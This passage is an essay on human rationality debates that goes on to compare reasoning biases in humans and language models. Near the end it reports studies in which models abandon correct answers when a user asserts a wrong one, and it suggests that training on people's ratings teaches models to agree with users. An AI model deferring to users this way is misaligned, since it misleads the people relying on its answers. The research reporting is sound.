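The results also may not require an evolutionary explanation. Several people will usually catch more mistakes than one, whatever reasoning evolved for. People may accept their own arguments too easily because their first answers feel right and checking takes effort, as the two-process explanation holds. Later experiments found that discussion also improves reasoning in Japan and among Maya villagers in Guatemala, so the benefit doesn't depend on a Western habit of debate. But people everywhere practice arguing, and the benefit could come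 from that practice.

### Do fallacies survive because they usually work?

Gabbay and Woods think that several of the listed fallacies are "cognitive virtues". Individuals have far less time and information than an institution such as NASA, and they need less of both if they take other people's word for things or generalise from a few cases. On this view, the fallacies persist because they usually lead people to the truth, or at least to a safe decision. For example, someone who avoids a kind of mushroom after getting sick once loses very little if the mushroom was harmless. Error management is based on the same reasoning.

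This is plausible for appeals to authority and arguments from ignorance. Nobody can check more than a tiny part of what they know, and the Cardiff participants gave more weight to a better source rather than accepting such arguments blindly. The main weakness is that nobody seems to have measured how often these arguments lead to true conclusions. Gigerenzer and Goldstein could calculate how often the football cue picked the larger city. To get a comparable figure for ad hominem arguments, researchers would need a large set of old disputes with known outcomes, such as disputes over claims about new drugs. They could then count how often distrust of a paid advocate pointed to the right side.

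An argument can also succeed without being a good guide to the truth. A salesman's appeal to a bogus expert succeeds if the customer buys. Agreeing with the majority can win a person allies even when the majority is wrong. If Mercier and Sperber are right that people look for reasons in order to persuade, a type of argument could last for centuries because it sways listeners or pleases those who already agree.

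Personal attacks may be an example of this. The Finns rated ad hominem arguments the weakest of the five types in the study, with an average of 1.71, so such arguments can hardly persist because most people find them convincing. The attacks in that study were mostly crude ones on whole groups of opponents, and a well-founded doubt about a witness's honesty might have scored much higher. A speaker's wish to rally their own side explains the crude attacks better than any success at finding the truth does.

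## Is an adaptive shortcut also a rational one?

A shortcut can be useful in at least three ways. It may have helped people's ancestors to reproduce, it may serve a person's own goals now, or it may lead to true beliefs. If a way of arguing has lasted because it usually leads people to the truth, as Gabbay and Woods think, it may seem odd to call it irrational. But evidence that a shortcut is useful in one of these ways is not evidence that it is useful in the others, and researchers who call a bias adaptive don't always make clear which they mean.

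### One belief, three answers

A gambler who has seen red come up six times in a row may feel sure that black is due. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 1997 that this expectation is often sensible outside casinos, because many natural events become more likely the longer they have been absent. After five days of rain, for example, a dry spell may in fact be due. A tendency to expect change could therefore have helped our ancestors survive and have children.

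The belief is false at a fair roulette wheel because past spins don't affect the next one. Whether it harms the gambler's goals depends on how he acts on it. A bet on black loses money no faster than a bet on red, so the belief costs him nothing if he was going to bet anyway, but it costs him a good deal if it leads him to raise his stake.

A false belief can also help the person who holds it. Schurz (2014), in *Cognitive success*, points out that more than half of a sleeping pill's effect comes from the patient's belief that it works. He treats such cases as exceptions. True beliefs help with almost any goal, because people have to predict the results of their actions to choose well.

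Reproductive success is less closely tied to a person's goals. A bee that stings an intruder dies, but the behaviour spreads because it protects sisters who carry many of the same genes. A habit of thought could likewise spread among humans without making anyone happier or better informed.

### Credit for evolution's work

In *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, Boudry and colleagues argue that some defenders of human reason credit people for what evolution has done. In their view, a rule that works doesn't make a person rational if natural selection simply equipped them with it, any more than the geometry of a web makes a spider rational.

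Their example is a baseball player catching a high ball. The player watches the ball and adjusts their running speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant, which brings them to the right place. Most players don't know they do this, and they are poor at predicting where a ball will land if they aren't allowed to run. Boudry and colleagues consider the catch neither rational nor irrational, because the player is acting automatically. To earn credit for rationality, a person needs some grasp of what they are trying to achieve and why their method might work.

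Pinker's account may explain why a gambler feels that black is due, but it doesn't excuse him for believing it if he knows how a roulette wheel works. Many experienced gamblers have the same feeling and overrule it. Someone watching an unfamiliar machine produce black and white balls would have a better excuse for expecting a pattern, because there might be one. A superstition can likewise be adaptive, by the logic of error management, and still be irrational in a person who has good evidence against it.

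Boudry and colleagues accept a different kind of defence, in which people gave a sensible answer to the question as they understood it. Someone who takes "probable" to mean "plausible" makes no mistake about Linda. Doctors mostly see patients who have come because of symptoms, so the frequency of a disease in the whole population may be the wrong base rate for them. Neither defence involves evolution. Both depend on what people understood, and the evidence on that is less favourable. A large replication still found the Linda effect with clearer wording, and doctors answering the Harvard question were told to assume they knew nothing about the person's symptoms.

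An ecological theorist has two good answers to the charge about credit. First, people don't apply their heuristics blindly. Some can explain why a familiar city is probably large, and they stop relying on familiarity when they have reason to distrust it. Boudry and colleagues agree that these people deserve credit. Second, people change strategies after feedback, often without noticing, so a rule may fit its surroundings because of the person's own learning.

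The other answer is that Boudry and colleagues ask for too much understanding. An experienced nurse may see that a baby is ill without being able to say how she knows. Philosophers called reliabilists hold, roughly, that a way of forming beliefs is rational if it tends to produce true ones, whether or not the person can explain it. Reliability seems the better standard for practised skills. By that standard the gambler is still irrational, because his way of predicting is no better than chance at a roulette table.

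### Does incoherence do any harm?

Reliabilists judge beliefs by whether they match the facts, while most of the classic experiments test coherence. Tversky and Kahneman warned that coherent judgements can still be unreasonable. Judgements can also be close to the truth without being coherent.

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, compare a coherent but false belief with an incoherent but more accurate one. A person who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, is coherent. Someone who is 99.9% sure that it does, and gives a 1% chance that it doesn't, is incoherent because the figures add up to 100.9%, but is far closer to the truth. In South Africa, Thabo Mbeki's government held a view like the first person's, and the delay in providing treatment led to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

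Nobody disputes that rationality takes more than coherence. Arkes and his co-authors also doubt that incoherence usually does harm. The standard argument that it does is the "money pump". Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up with B again and less money. The three researchers found 107 articles on the subject, and none described a person who had been repeatedly exploited in this way.

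They also searched for evidence about preference reversals. In a typical case, a person chooses lottery A over lottery B but prices A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, which she prefers, and buy A back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether such reversals cost people money. In one, the share of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of such trading. In another, a group's total number of reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three trades.

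Arkes and colleagues concluded that people quickly learn to avoid exploitation. This is true, but they learn from their losses, so incoherence did harm them. People have little chance to learn this way when choosing a pension or a mortgage, because they do so only a few times and the results may take decades to appear. Arkes and colleagues also point out that the lack of evidence for harm does not show that incoherence is harmless, because so few researchers have looked.

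Their best evidence on a real decision comes from Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), who asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about the PSA test for prostate cancer. The consistency of the economists' probability estimates was not correlated with their accuracy. However, the men's beliefs also did not explain whether they had taken the test. Because even accurate beliefs made no visible difference, the study can't show that incoherent beliefs are harmless.

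Arkes and colleagues also describe a case in which incoherence clearly harms someone other than the reasoner. In a 2003 study, 127 advanced law students read files from rape trials that included DNA evidence. When the files gave the evidence as probabilities, 55% of the students found the defendant guilty, compared with 33% when the files gave the same evidence as natural frequencies. An expert witness's choice between these formats should not affect whether a defendant is convicted.

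### Two arguments for coherence

Defenders of coherence argue mainly from what incoherent judgements commit a person to, so they don't have to show that swindlers are common. Suppose someone thinks Linda has a 20% chance of being a bank teller and a 30% chance of being a feminist bank teller. If that person bets by these figures, they will pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and sell for 20 cents a ticket that pays $1 if Linda is a bank teller.

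She then loses money whatever Linda does for a living. Her estimates are also further from the truth than they need to be. If a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, her total error is the sum of the squared gaps between her estimates and those values. Changing both estimates to 25% reduces this total in every possible case.

| The truth about Linda | Result of the two bets | Error with 20% and 30% | Error with 25% and 25% |
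|---|---|---|---|
| Feminist bank teller | Loses $0.10 | 1.130 | 1.125 |
| Bank teller but not an active feminist | Loses $1.10 | 0.730 | 0.625 |
| Not a bank teller | Loses $0.10 | 0.130 | 0.125 |

Both results are general. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proved the one about bets in the first half of the twentieth century. De Finetti later proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth, measured by squared error, however things turn out. The point is simpler for plain beliefs, since beliefs that contradict one another can't all be true.

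These proofs show that an incoherent person could do better, but not that looking for the improvement is worth the effort. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 3,000 beliefs, which make 4,498,500 pairs. At one second a pair, checking them all for consistency would take about 156 eight-hour days (the article mistakenly says more than six years). Checking pairs would still miss some inconsistencies. Someone who thinks that city A is larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A has made a mistake, yet any two of the three judgements are compatible.

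A more coherent method can also produce worse decisions. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* compares two ways of choosing between these cars.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

Suppose car A is safer than car B, which is safer than car C, and the safer cars cost more. A buyer who always chooses the cheapest car is consistent but gets the least safe one. A more sensible buyer ignores price differences under $1,000 and chooses the safer car. She chooses A over B and B over C for safety, but C over A because C is $1,200 cheaper. Her rule will usually get her a better car, but it makes her preferences circular. She could avoid this by weighing price against safety in every case, but that takes more work.

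Some choices only appear incoherent. A polite guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl but not when there is only one, so a second apple seems to reverse his preference. Biologists have also shown that an animal may do best to choose feeding place B over A, C over B, and A over C. Arkes and colleagues conclude that coherence can't be a universal test of rationality. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay reply in *Blame the Norm. On the Challenge of Ecological Rationality* that the animal's choices are coherent. The animal expects its present options to remain available, so the value of feeding at A depends on what else is on offer. Likewise, taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two.

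The reply is right about these cases, but if a theorist may redescribe the options whenever a choice looks inconsistent, no choice can break the rule. Limiting such redescription requires independent evidence about what the chooser wants, which Arkes and colleagues had asked for.

### When the experimenters have the norm wrong

Experimenters can also misapply a rule themselves. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky examined the belief that a basketball player who has just scored several times has a "hot hand" and is more likely to score again. They found no sign of a hot hand in players' shooting records, and the belief became a standard example of a fallacy. Boudry and colleagues still listed it as one in 2014, though they added that the idea wasn't implausible in itself.

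The mistake is easiest to see with three flips of a fair coin. For each possible sequence, we can calculate what share of the flips that follow a head are also heads, then average those shares across all the sequences.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of them that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 |
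| TTH | 0 | – |
| TTT | 0 | – |

Six sequences have a share to report, and their average is

(1 + ½ + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0) ÷ 6 = 5/12,

or about 42%. Most people, including most statisticians, expect 50%. The coin is still fair, since 4 of the 8 flips that follow a head are heads. But the average gives every sequence the same weight, and HHH, with two heads that follow heads, counts no more than HTT.

Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo noticed that the basketball research had averaged players' records in this way. If a player hits half of 100 shots by chance, the expected share of hits after three hits in a row is about 46%. Players who scored equally often after hits and after misses were therefore doing better after hits than they would by chance. In a 2018 article, Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the figures from the 1985 shooting experiment and found that the evidence favoured a hot hand. Fans may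 still exaggerate it, since the correction shows that streaks exist but not that they are as strong as people think.

So for three decades, researchers cited a roughly correct belief as a textbook error. Miller and Sanjurjo found the mistake by using the probability calculus, so the calculus itself was not at fault. This supports the main claim of *Blame the Norm*, that the problem is usually how people apply the classical rules, not the rules themselves.

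### Do able people show which norm is right?

Stanovich and West proposed a way to check whether experimenters are using the right norm. If more able people tend to give an answer, or people tend to move towards it after hearing the arguments on both sides, that is evidence for the norm behind it. They took the correlations between ability and normative answers as support for the standard norms, and thought it less likely that the most able people systematically misunderstand the questions.

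The argument has some force when people change their minds in one direction. Nearly everyone who hears why the better squash player should want a longer game accepts the reason at once, and it is hard to imagine an argument that would change their minds back. People accept other norms less readily. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against the principle that most people break in the Allais problem, and few of those who had broken it changed their answers.

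The weakness of Stanovich's argument is that able and well-informed people often learned the norm from the same teachers. Relying on their judgment can go badly wrong. In the case of the hot hand, the people who knew most about statistics were the readiest to call the fans mistaken. Schurz adds the logical objection that no fact about what people accept can by itself establish what they ought to accept. Stanovich therefore needs the further premise that able people are better judges of norms, which is reasonable for a short proof they can check but doubtful for a convention they were taught.

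### What the two camps still dispute

In *Ending the Rationality Wars*, Samuels and colleagues argue that psychologists who study biases and those who defend heuristics agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. The first group has called humans "uniformly probability-blind", and the second has announced that cognitive illusions disappear. Their more careful claims can both be true, since the first group says that people get many problems wrong and the second that people get many others right.

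Samuels and his co-authors check this by separating what researchers evaluate from the standard they use. Researchers may evaluate people's judgements or the mental mechanisms that produce them. They may ask whether these follow logic and probability, are accurate today, were accurate in the conditions the mechanisms evolved for, or are the best possible given the mind's limits. The three philosophers find that none of these readings produces a real dispute about how rational people are.

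They do find disputes about three other things: whether labels such as "representativeness" explain anything, whether a problem such as the one about engineers and lawyers has a single correct answer, and what probability means. Gigerenzer has argued that, if probabilities are frequencies, it makes no sense to speak of the probability that one woman is a bank teller, so no answer about Linda can violate the probability calculus. Samuels and colleagues reply that people should then refuse to answer, as they would if someone asked "Is Linda taller than?", so giving a number to such a meaningless question is also an error.

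Their proposed reconciliation depends on vague words like "many" and "some". Two researchers can agree that people make many errors and still disagree about whether these affect one decision in ten or one in a thousand outside the laboratory. In later work with Arkes and Hertwig, Gigerenzer also takes the disagreement well beyond rhetoric by denying that coherence is a general standard of rationality.

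Schurz partly agrees with each side on that question. He draws on mathematical results showing that no method of predicting the future from the past is best in every environment. As a simple example, for any fixed rule that forecasts whether it will rain tomorrow, some possible run of weather does the opposite of what the rule predicts every day. A different rule would be right every time in that weather. Logic and coherent probabilities aren't enough to choose a rule, because they don't determine which patterns will continue.

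This favours the ecological view but also creates a dilemma for it. Following a complete list of which heuristic to use in which environment would itself be a method that is best everywhere, and no such method can exist. But without fairly general guidance, people whose surroundings keep changing could not choose their heuristics well.

Schurz's solution is to combine a general rule with local ones. Under the general rule, a person tracks how well each available method has predicted so far and gives more weight to those that have done better. One version of this rule provably does as well in the long run as the person's best available method, in any environment, though it may do slightly worse at first. The proof covers only methods the person already has, and it guarantees equal performance only over an infinitely long run, which no one has. It also doesn't show that people follow such a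 rule. But the rule does provide a standard for choosing between heuristics without knowing the environment in advance.

How much accuracy or effort a person should give up for coherence is still disputed. Researchers could test part of this question by measuring the coherence and accuracy of the same people's beliefs about their savings or health, then following the results for several years. If coherence predicted better results among people whose beliefs were equally accurate, Arkes and colleagues would be wrong to treat it as a side issue.

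## Judging human and machine reasoning by one standard

Researchers disagree about how to judge human reasoning, and the same question arises for language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions. People count as reasoners despite their systematic errors, so the same errors in a model may not show that it can't reason. They could still be a good reason not to rely on it.

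### Early comparisons

In 2019 OpenAI released samples of text from GPT-2, an early language model. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Constantin (2019) found that the samples looked normal when she skimmed them but absurd when she read them closely. One described a four-horned unicorn that scientists had named after its "distinctive horn". Some of her acquaintances found nothing wrong with the samples even when looking for flaws.

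She concluded that GPT-2 could pass for a person on autopilot, the inattentive state that the photocopier study was meant to reveal. She also agreed with the economist Robin Hanson that much of what people say and write, including many student essays, combines words that usually appear together. Her evidence was a few anecdotes, and OpenAI had chosen the best samples of GPT-2's output. But she was right that people often compare a machine's output with careful human thought, which is only part of what people do. She thought that machine learning was generally incapable of explicit reasoning, which is no longer true.

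Researchers soon gave language models the puzzles psychologists had used to test people. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reported that models, like people, show belief bias. For the published version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new problems that the models could not have memorised and gave the same problems to people. Both models and people tended to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and syllogisms that were hard for people tended to be hard for models too. On Wason's four-card task, however, the larger models did better than most people and made different mistakes.

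### What later models get wrong

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) gave 45 models multiple-choice problems and collected more than 2.8 million answers. The problems covered eight biases: anchoring, availability, confirmation bias, framing, representativeness, loss aversion, reading a meaning into ambiguous events, and blaming a person's character for behaviour that the situation might explain. The study scored between 17.8% and 57.3% of answers as biased, depending on the model.

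Knipper and colleagues conclude that models with more than 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, can reduce bias by up to 39.5%. That figure equals the gap between the best and worst models (57.3 − 17.8), which came from different companies and differed in more than size. Comparing models within one family, Qwen2.5, better shows the effect of size.

| Parameters (billions) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 | 72 |
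|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased answers | 57.3% | 54.4% | 40.5% | 38.9% | 33.7% | 30.6% | 30.6% |

Increasing model size helped a great deal up to 32 billion parameters but made no difference beyond that. When the questions went from the barest wording to a much more detailed one, availability errors fell from 28% to 13% across all the models, but the tendency to blame a person's character rose from 33% to 45%.

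These rates are hard to interpret because some of the "unbiased" answers are doubtful. In one example, an electrician and a therapist are described, one in overalls and the other in dress trousers, and the question is which is the therapist. The study counts "either" as the right answer, but if electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, the clothes are evidence. A model that chose at random would also give many answers that count as biased. The study had no human comparison group.

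*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested commercial models from eight companies on probability problems with provable answers, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook exercises but only 59% on 20 problems designed to mislead intuition. The best model scored 84% on the misleading problems. Step-by-step reasoning usually helped.

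The models hardly ever made the classic errors when the famous puzzles had their usual wording. When Avena and colleagues changed the story but kept the mathematics, performance fell by over 20% on average. Some of the stronger models still recognised the original puzzle, so the drop may understate how much the models relied on memory.

One problem was a version of the Monty Hall puzzle with a different right answer. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors and the player picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it. The player should switch, because the first pick is right only a third of the time. In the altered version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep that the player wants. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens one of the other doors that hide a sheep, choosing at random if there are two, and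 reveals the ordinary one.

If the player's door hides the valuable sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the ordinary sheep, he could not have done so, and if it hides the car, the chance was one half. The three cases were equally likely at the start, so

P(valuable sheep behind the player's door) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0 + ½) = 2/3.

The player should therefore stay. Several models recommended switching, which is the right answer to the famous puzzle.

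Avena and colleagues then added a user's wrong opinion to the misleading problems. Relative to its earlier level, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 11% when the user gave only a wrong answer, and by 7% when the user also gave an argument written by the researchers. It fell by 34% when the argument came from a model that had got the problem wrong, which would take a model from 60% correct to about 40%. Every model lost some accuracy, and step-by-step reasoning did not clearly reduce the loss.

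The researchers suggest that model-written arguments are persuasive because they resemble correct ones. But these arguments also supported wrong answers that a strong model had reached, and other models may have been close to giving those answers anyway. Researchers could separate the two effects by pairing the same wrong answer with both kinds of argument.

Models can also accept myths they would otherwise reject when they are given an argument for them. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, found that four models accepted between 8% and 24% of 50 popular myths, such as the idea that people are either left-brained or right-brained. The human results they used for comparison were 51% and 63%. When the models received a passage defending each myth, three of them accepted between 41% and 65%, while the fourth accepted 4%.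 The study didn't test people with the same passages, so it doesn't show whether models are easier to sway than people.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether more reasoning reduces bias by giving seven models 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases. The bias score was how far an irrelevant detail shifted the average answer, as a fraction of the answer scale. Models that reasoned before answering were no less biased than similar models that did not, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

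Only anchoring went in the usual human direction, with a score of 0.16, or about 1.6 points on a scale with 11 options. Framing went the other way, at −0.34. The researchers who wrote the scenarios had found human-like biases in other models, so this reversal needs checking with more scenarios. Some of the models also reasoned very little. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged under 120 tokens (words or pieces of words), however high Kraishan set the limit.

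Companies have since released stronger models than any of those tested, so the error rates probably overstate how often the best current models make mistakes.

### Where a model's biases come from

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists three sources of bias. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text that contains people's errors. The second is fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers or from people's ratings of its answers, and the raters may reward answers that share their own biases. The third is the model's design, which can cause errors, for instance by making the order of the information matter too much, and these errors could resemble human ones even though the model didn't learn them from people.

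Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, each on its own fine-tuning data and on the other's, and measured 32 biases. Versions that shared a pretrained model had more similar biases than versions that shared fine-tuning data. The same was true of two other models that outside developers had fine-tuned.

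This doesn't show that human text was responsible, because the two main models also differed in design. The biases also weren't always visible before fine-tuning. On one measure of belief bias, the model OLMo scored 0.00 after pretraining and 0.53 after fine-tuning. Pretraining seems to influence which biases a model is prone to, and fine-tuning affects whether they show. All of these models were small and are now old.

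Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the source of belief bias inside ten models. The table shows how often two of those models judged an argument's validity correctly, alongside figures for people from the three 1983 experiments by Evans, Barston and Pollard. The last column shows the average advantage in accuracy, in percentage points, when belief and logic point to the same answer.

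| Correct judgements | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Effect of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1983 | 89% | 56% | 29% | 90% | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | 100% | 61% | 68% | 98% | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | 99% | 93% | 87% | 100% | 10 |
| Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | 97% | 61% | 91% | 97% | 21 |
| Qwen3-14B, step by step | 95% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 1 |

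The people and the models judged different syllogisms, so the comparison is rough. But people erred mostly by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions, while Qwen3 erred mostly by rejecting valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

A model represents text as long lists of numbers. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the lists for arguments the model classified as valid and subtracted the average for those it classified as invalid. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that represents "valid". They found a direction for "true" in the same way. The similarity between the two directions was about 0.5 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Unrelated concepts scored close to 0.

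Adding the "true" direction to the model's internal numbers often changed its answer on whether an argument was valid, so the overlap between truth and validity can cause errors. When the researchers applied a correction to separate the two concepts, Qwen2.5's belief effect fell from 35 points to 7, with no loss of accuracy. They suspect that the overlap comes from the training text, where valid arguments usually have true premises, but they haven't tested this.

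### Which human explanations carry over

If Bertolazzi and colleagues are right about the training text, the ecological view explains belief bias in models well. Believability would be a useful sign of validity in most of that text, and it would mislead only on problems where a believable conclusion is invalid or an unbelievable one is valid. The same goes for the advice to switch doors, which is right in the standard Monty Hall problem.

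The upbringing view also applies to models, since they learn their habits from training. A model that recommends switching in the altered game is much like the French pupils who gave an answer for the captain's age. But models learn from vastly more text than any person reads, and nobody has shown that they learn as children do.

The two-process view fits some of the results. Step-by-step reasoning nearly removed belief bias and helped with the probability problems, much as deliberation sometimes corrects people's intuitions. It did not help with Kraishan's scenarios, perhaps because these gave the models no clear rule for checking an answer. The students in Nairobi also gained little from thinking longer. These similar results do not show that models have two kinds of process.

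The cost-based explanations have the least support. Computation costs money, so the savings from less computation might justify a model's errors, but none of these studies tested whether they do. Error management relies on natural selection, which did not shape language models, but training on ratings could have a similar effect. If raters penalize disagreement more than a polite mistake, a model will learn to agree with users. Avena and colleagues mention an early suggestion that models defer to users because developers train them to win approval.

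People and models can make the same error for different reasons, so a remedy that works for people may not work for models. Researchers have to test the remedy on both.

### What makes a comparison fair

Performance on one occasion may not reflect competence. A person or a model can get a question wrong because of a misreading, a short deadline or a ban on tools, and can get one right by recalling the answer instead of working it out. Those who refuse to answer, as Luria's villagers did, may still be able to.

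People and models should get the same instructions and the same form of answer. Lampinen and colleagues made both choose exactly two cards in Wason's task, so neither could gain from a looser format. Both should also have the same tools, including paper, books, web search and calculators. Equal time is harder to define, because a computer can do in a second what takes a person an hour. Researchers can instead vary the time each side gets and report how accuracy changes. The problems should be new to both sides, which rules out most famous puzzles.

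The comparison also needs a stated standard, such as the average person, an expert or a formal rule. On the abstract version of Wason's task, even academic mathematicians scored below 50% in a study that Lampinen and colleagues cite. A model that solved 60% would outperform both the average person and those mathematicians, but would still be wrong 40% of the time by the rules of logic.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

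In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking", which Kraishan cites as evidence that models' reasoning effort collapses when problems get hard. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The models solved small versions but failed completely on large ones, even when the researchers gave them the method. Many readers took this as proof that models don't reason.

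Alex Lawsen replied that the test required models to write out every move, which could exceed the permitted length of an answer. When he asked instead for a short program that would produce the moves, models did well. He also pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed them. The length limit explains only some of the Tower of Hanoi failures. In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models work in stages and found that they still struggled at around eight disks. The models easily solved large river-crossing puzzles that had solutions.

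Knowing the method doesn't guarantee a long solution without mistakes. If someone gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and their slips are independent, the chance of making 1,023 correct moves in a row is

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36.

A solver with a 99% chance of getting each move right has about a 1 in 29,000 chance of completing the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error. Few people could write out that many moves without a slip, and the Apple study did not test any human participants.

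In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They split the task into single steps and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The models could evidently choose the next move when they had the right instructions, but they had lacked the reliability to do it hundreds of times in a row. That unreliability matters in practice, but it is different from being unable to reason.

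### The diagnosis study

*Building Medical Superintelligence*, an October 2026 announcement by Microsoft AI, compares an AI system with generalist physicians on simulated cases that they worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

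Physicians without reference materials scored 22%, according to Park (2026) in a report for the Korean news site iNews24. Using textbooks and web searches seems to have added 14 points, cutting the system's lead from 61 points to 47. In the 2025 version of the test, 21 generalists scored 19.9%, but The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that they could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes the system as imitating a panel of physicians, so doctors working alone were compared with a simulated team.

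It also matters which doctors the system is compared with. Park reports TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would normally handle such hard cases. The study is therefore strong evidence that the system can beat a lone generalist on written cases, but it doesn't show that the system would beat a hospital's specialists.

Models may also have read some of the journal's published cases during training. This is less likely to explain the emergency results, which came from hospital data. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, where doctors and the system will work with information that no one has organized into a case report.

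### Two common arguments

People often defend a model by saying that people make the same mistake. This is a good reply to the claim that the mistake proves a model can't reason. By that standard, hardly anyone could reason, since almost everyone sometimes accepts an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. But the defence needs evidence that people make the mistake about as often on the same problems. Lampinen and colleagues have such evidence for belief bias, whereas Avena and colleagues did not test people on their altered Monty Hall puzzle.

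The fact that people make the same mistakes as a model doesn't show that the model is safe to rely on. A hospital needs to know how often the model is wrong, how much harm its mistakes do and whether the doctors it would replace do better. If those doctors are specialists, the model should be judged against them rather than against an average person. Copies of one model are also likely to repeat each other's errors, so asking a second copy may help less than asking a second doctor.

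A single wrong answer, however absurd, may be a slip, so it doesn't prove that a model doesn't reason, though critics often argue that it does. It does refute a claim that the model is always right. It can also be informative when it is just what memorisation would produce, like the advice to switch doors in the altered game, but researchers still need to repeat the problem and vary it.

A model's mistakes on puzzles about sheep and doors don't prove that it never reasons. Princeton students who said the ball cost ten cents could surely do the algebra. Avena and colleagues cite a report that language models reached 95% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad. Because the contest sets new problems and requires full proofs, memory alone can't easily explain that score.

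One impressive answer proves little about reasoning ability, since models that solved famous puzzles often failed when the story changed. To test whether a model or a person can solve a certain kind of problem, researchers should change the story and the numbers, include cases where the familiar answer is wrong, and count how often the answers are right.
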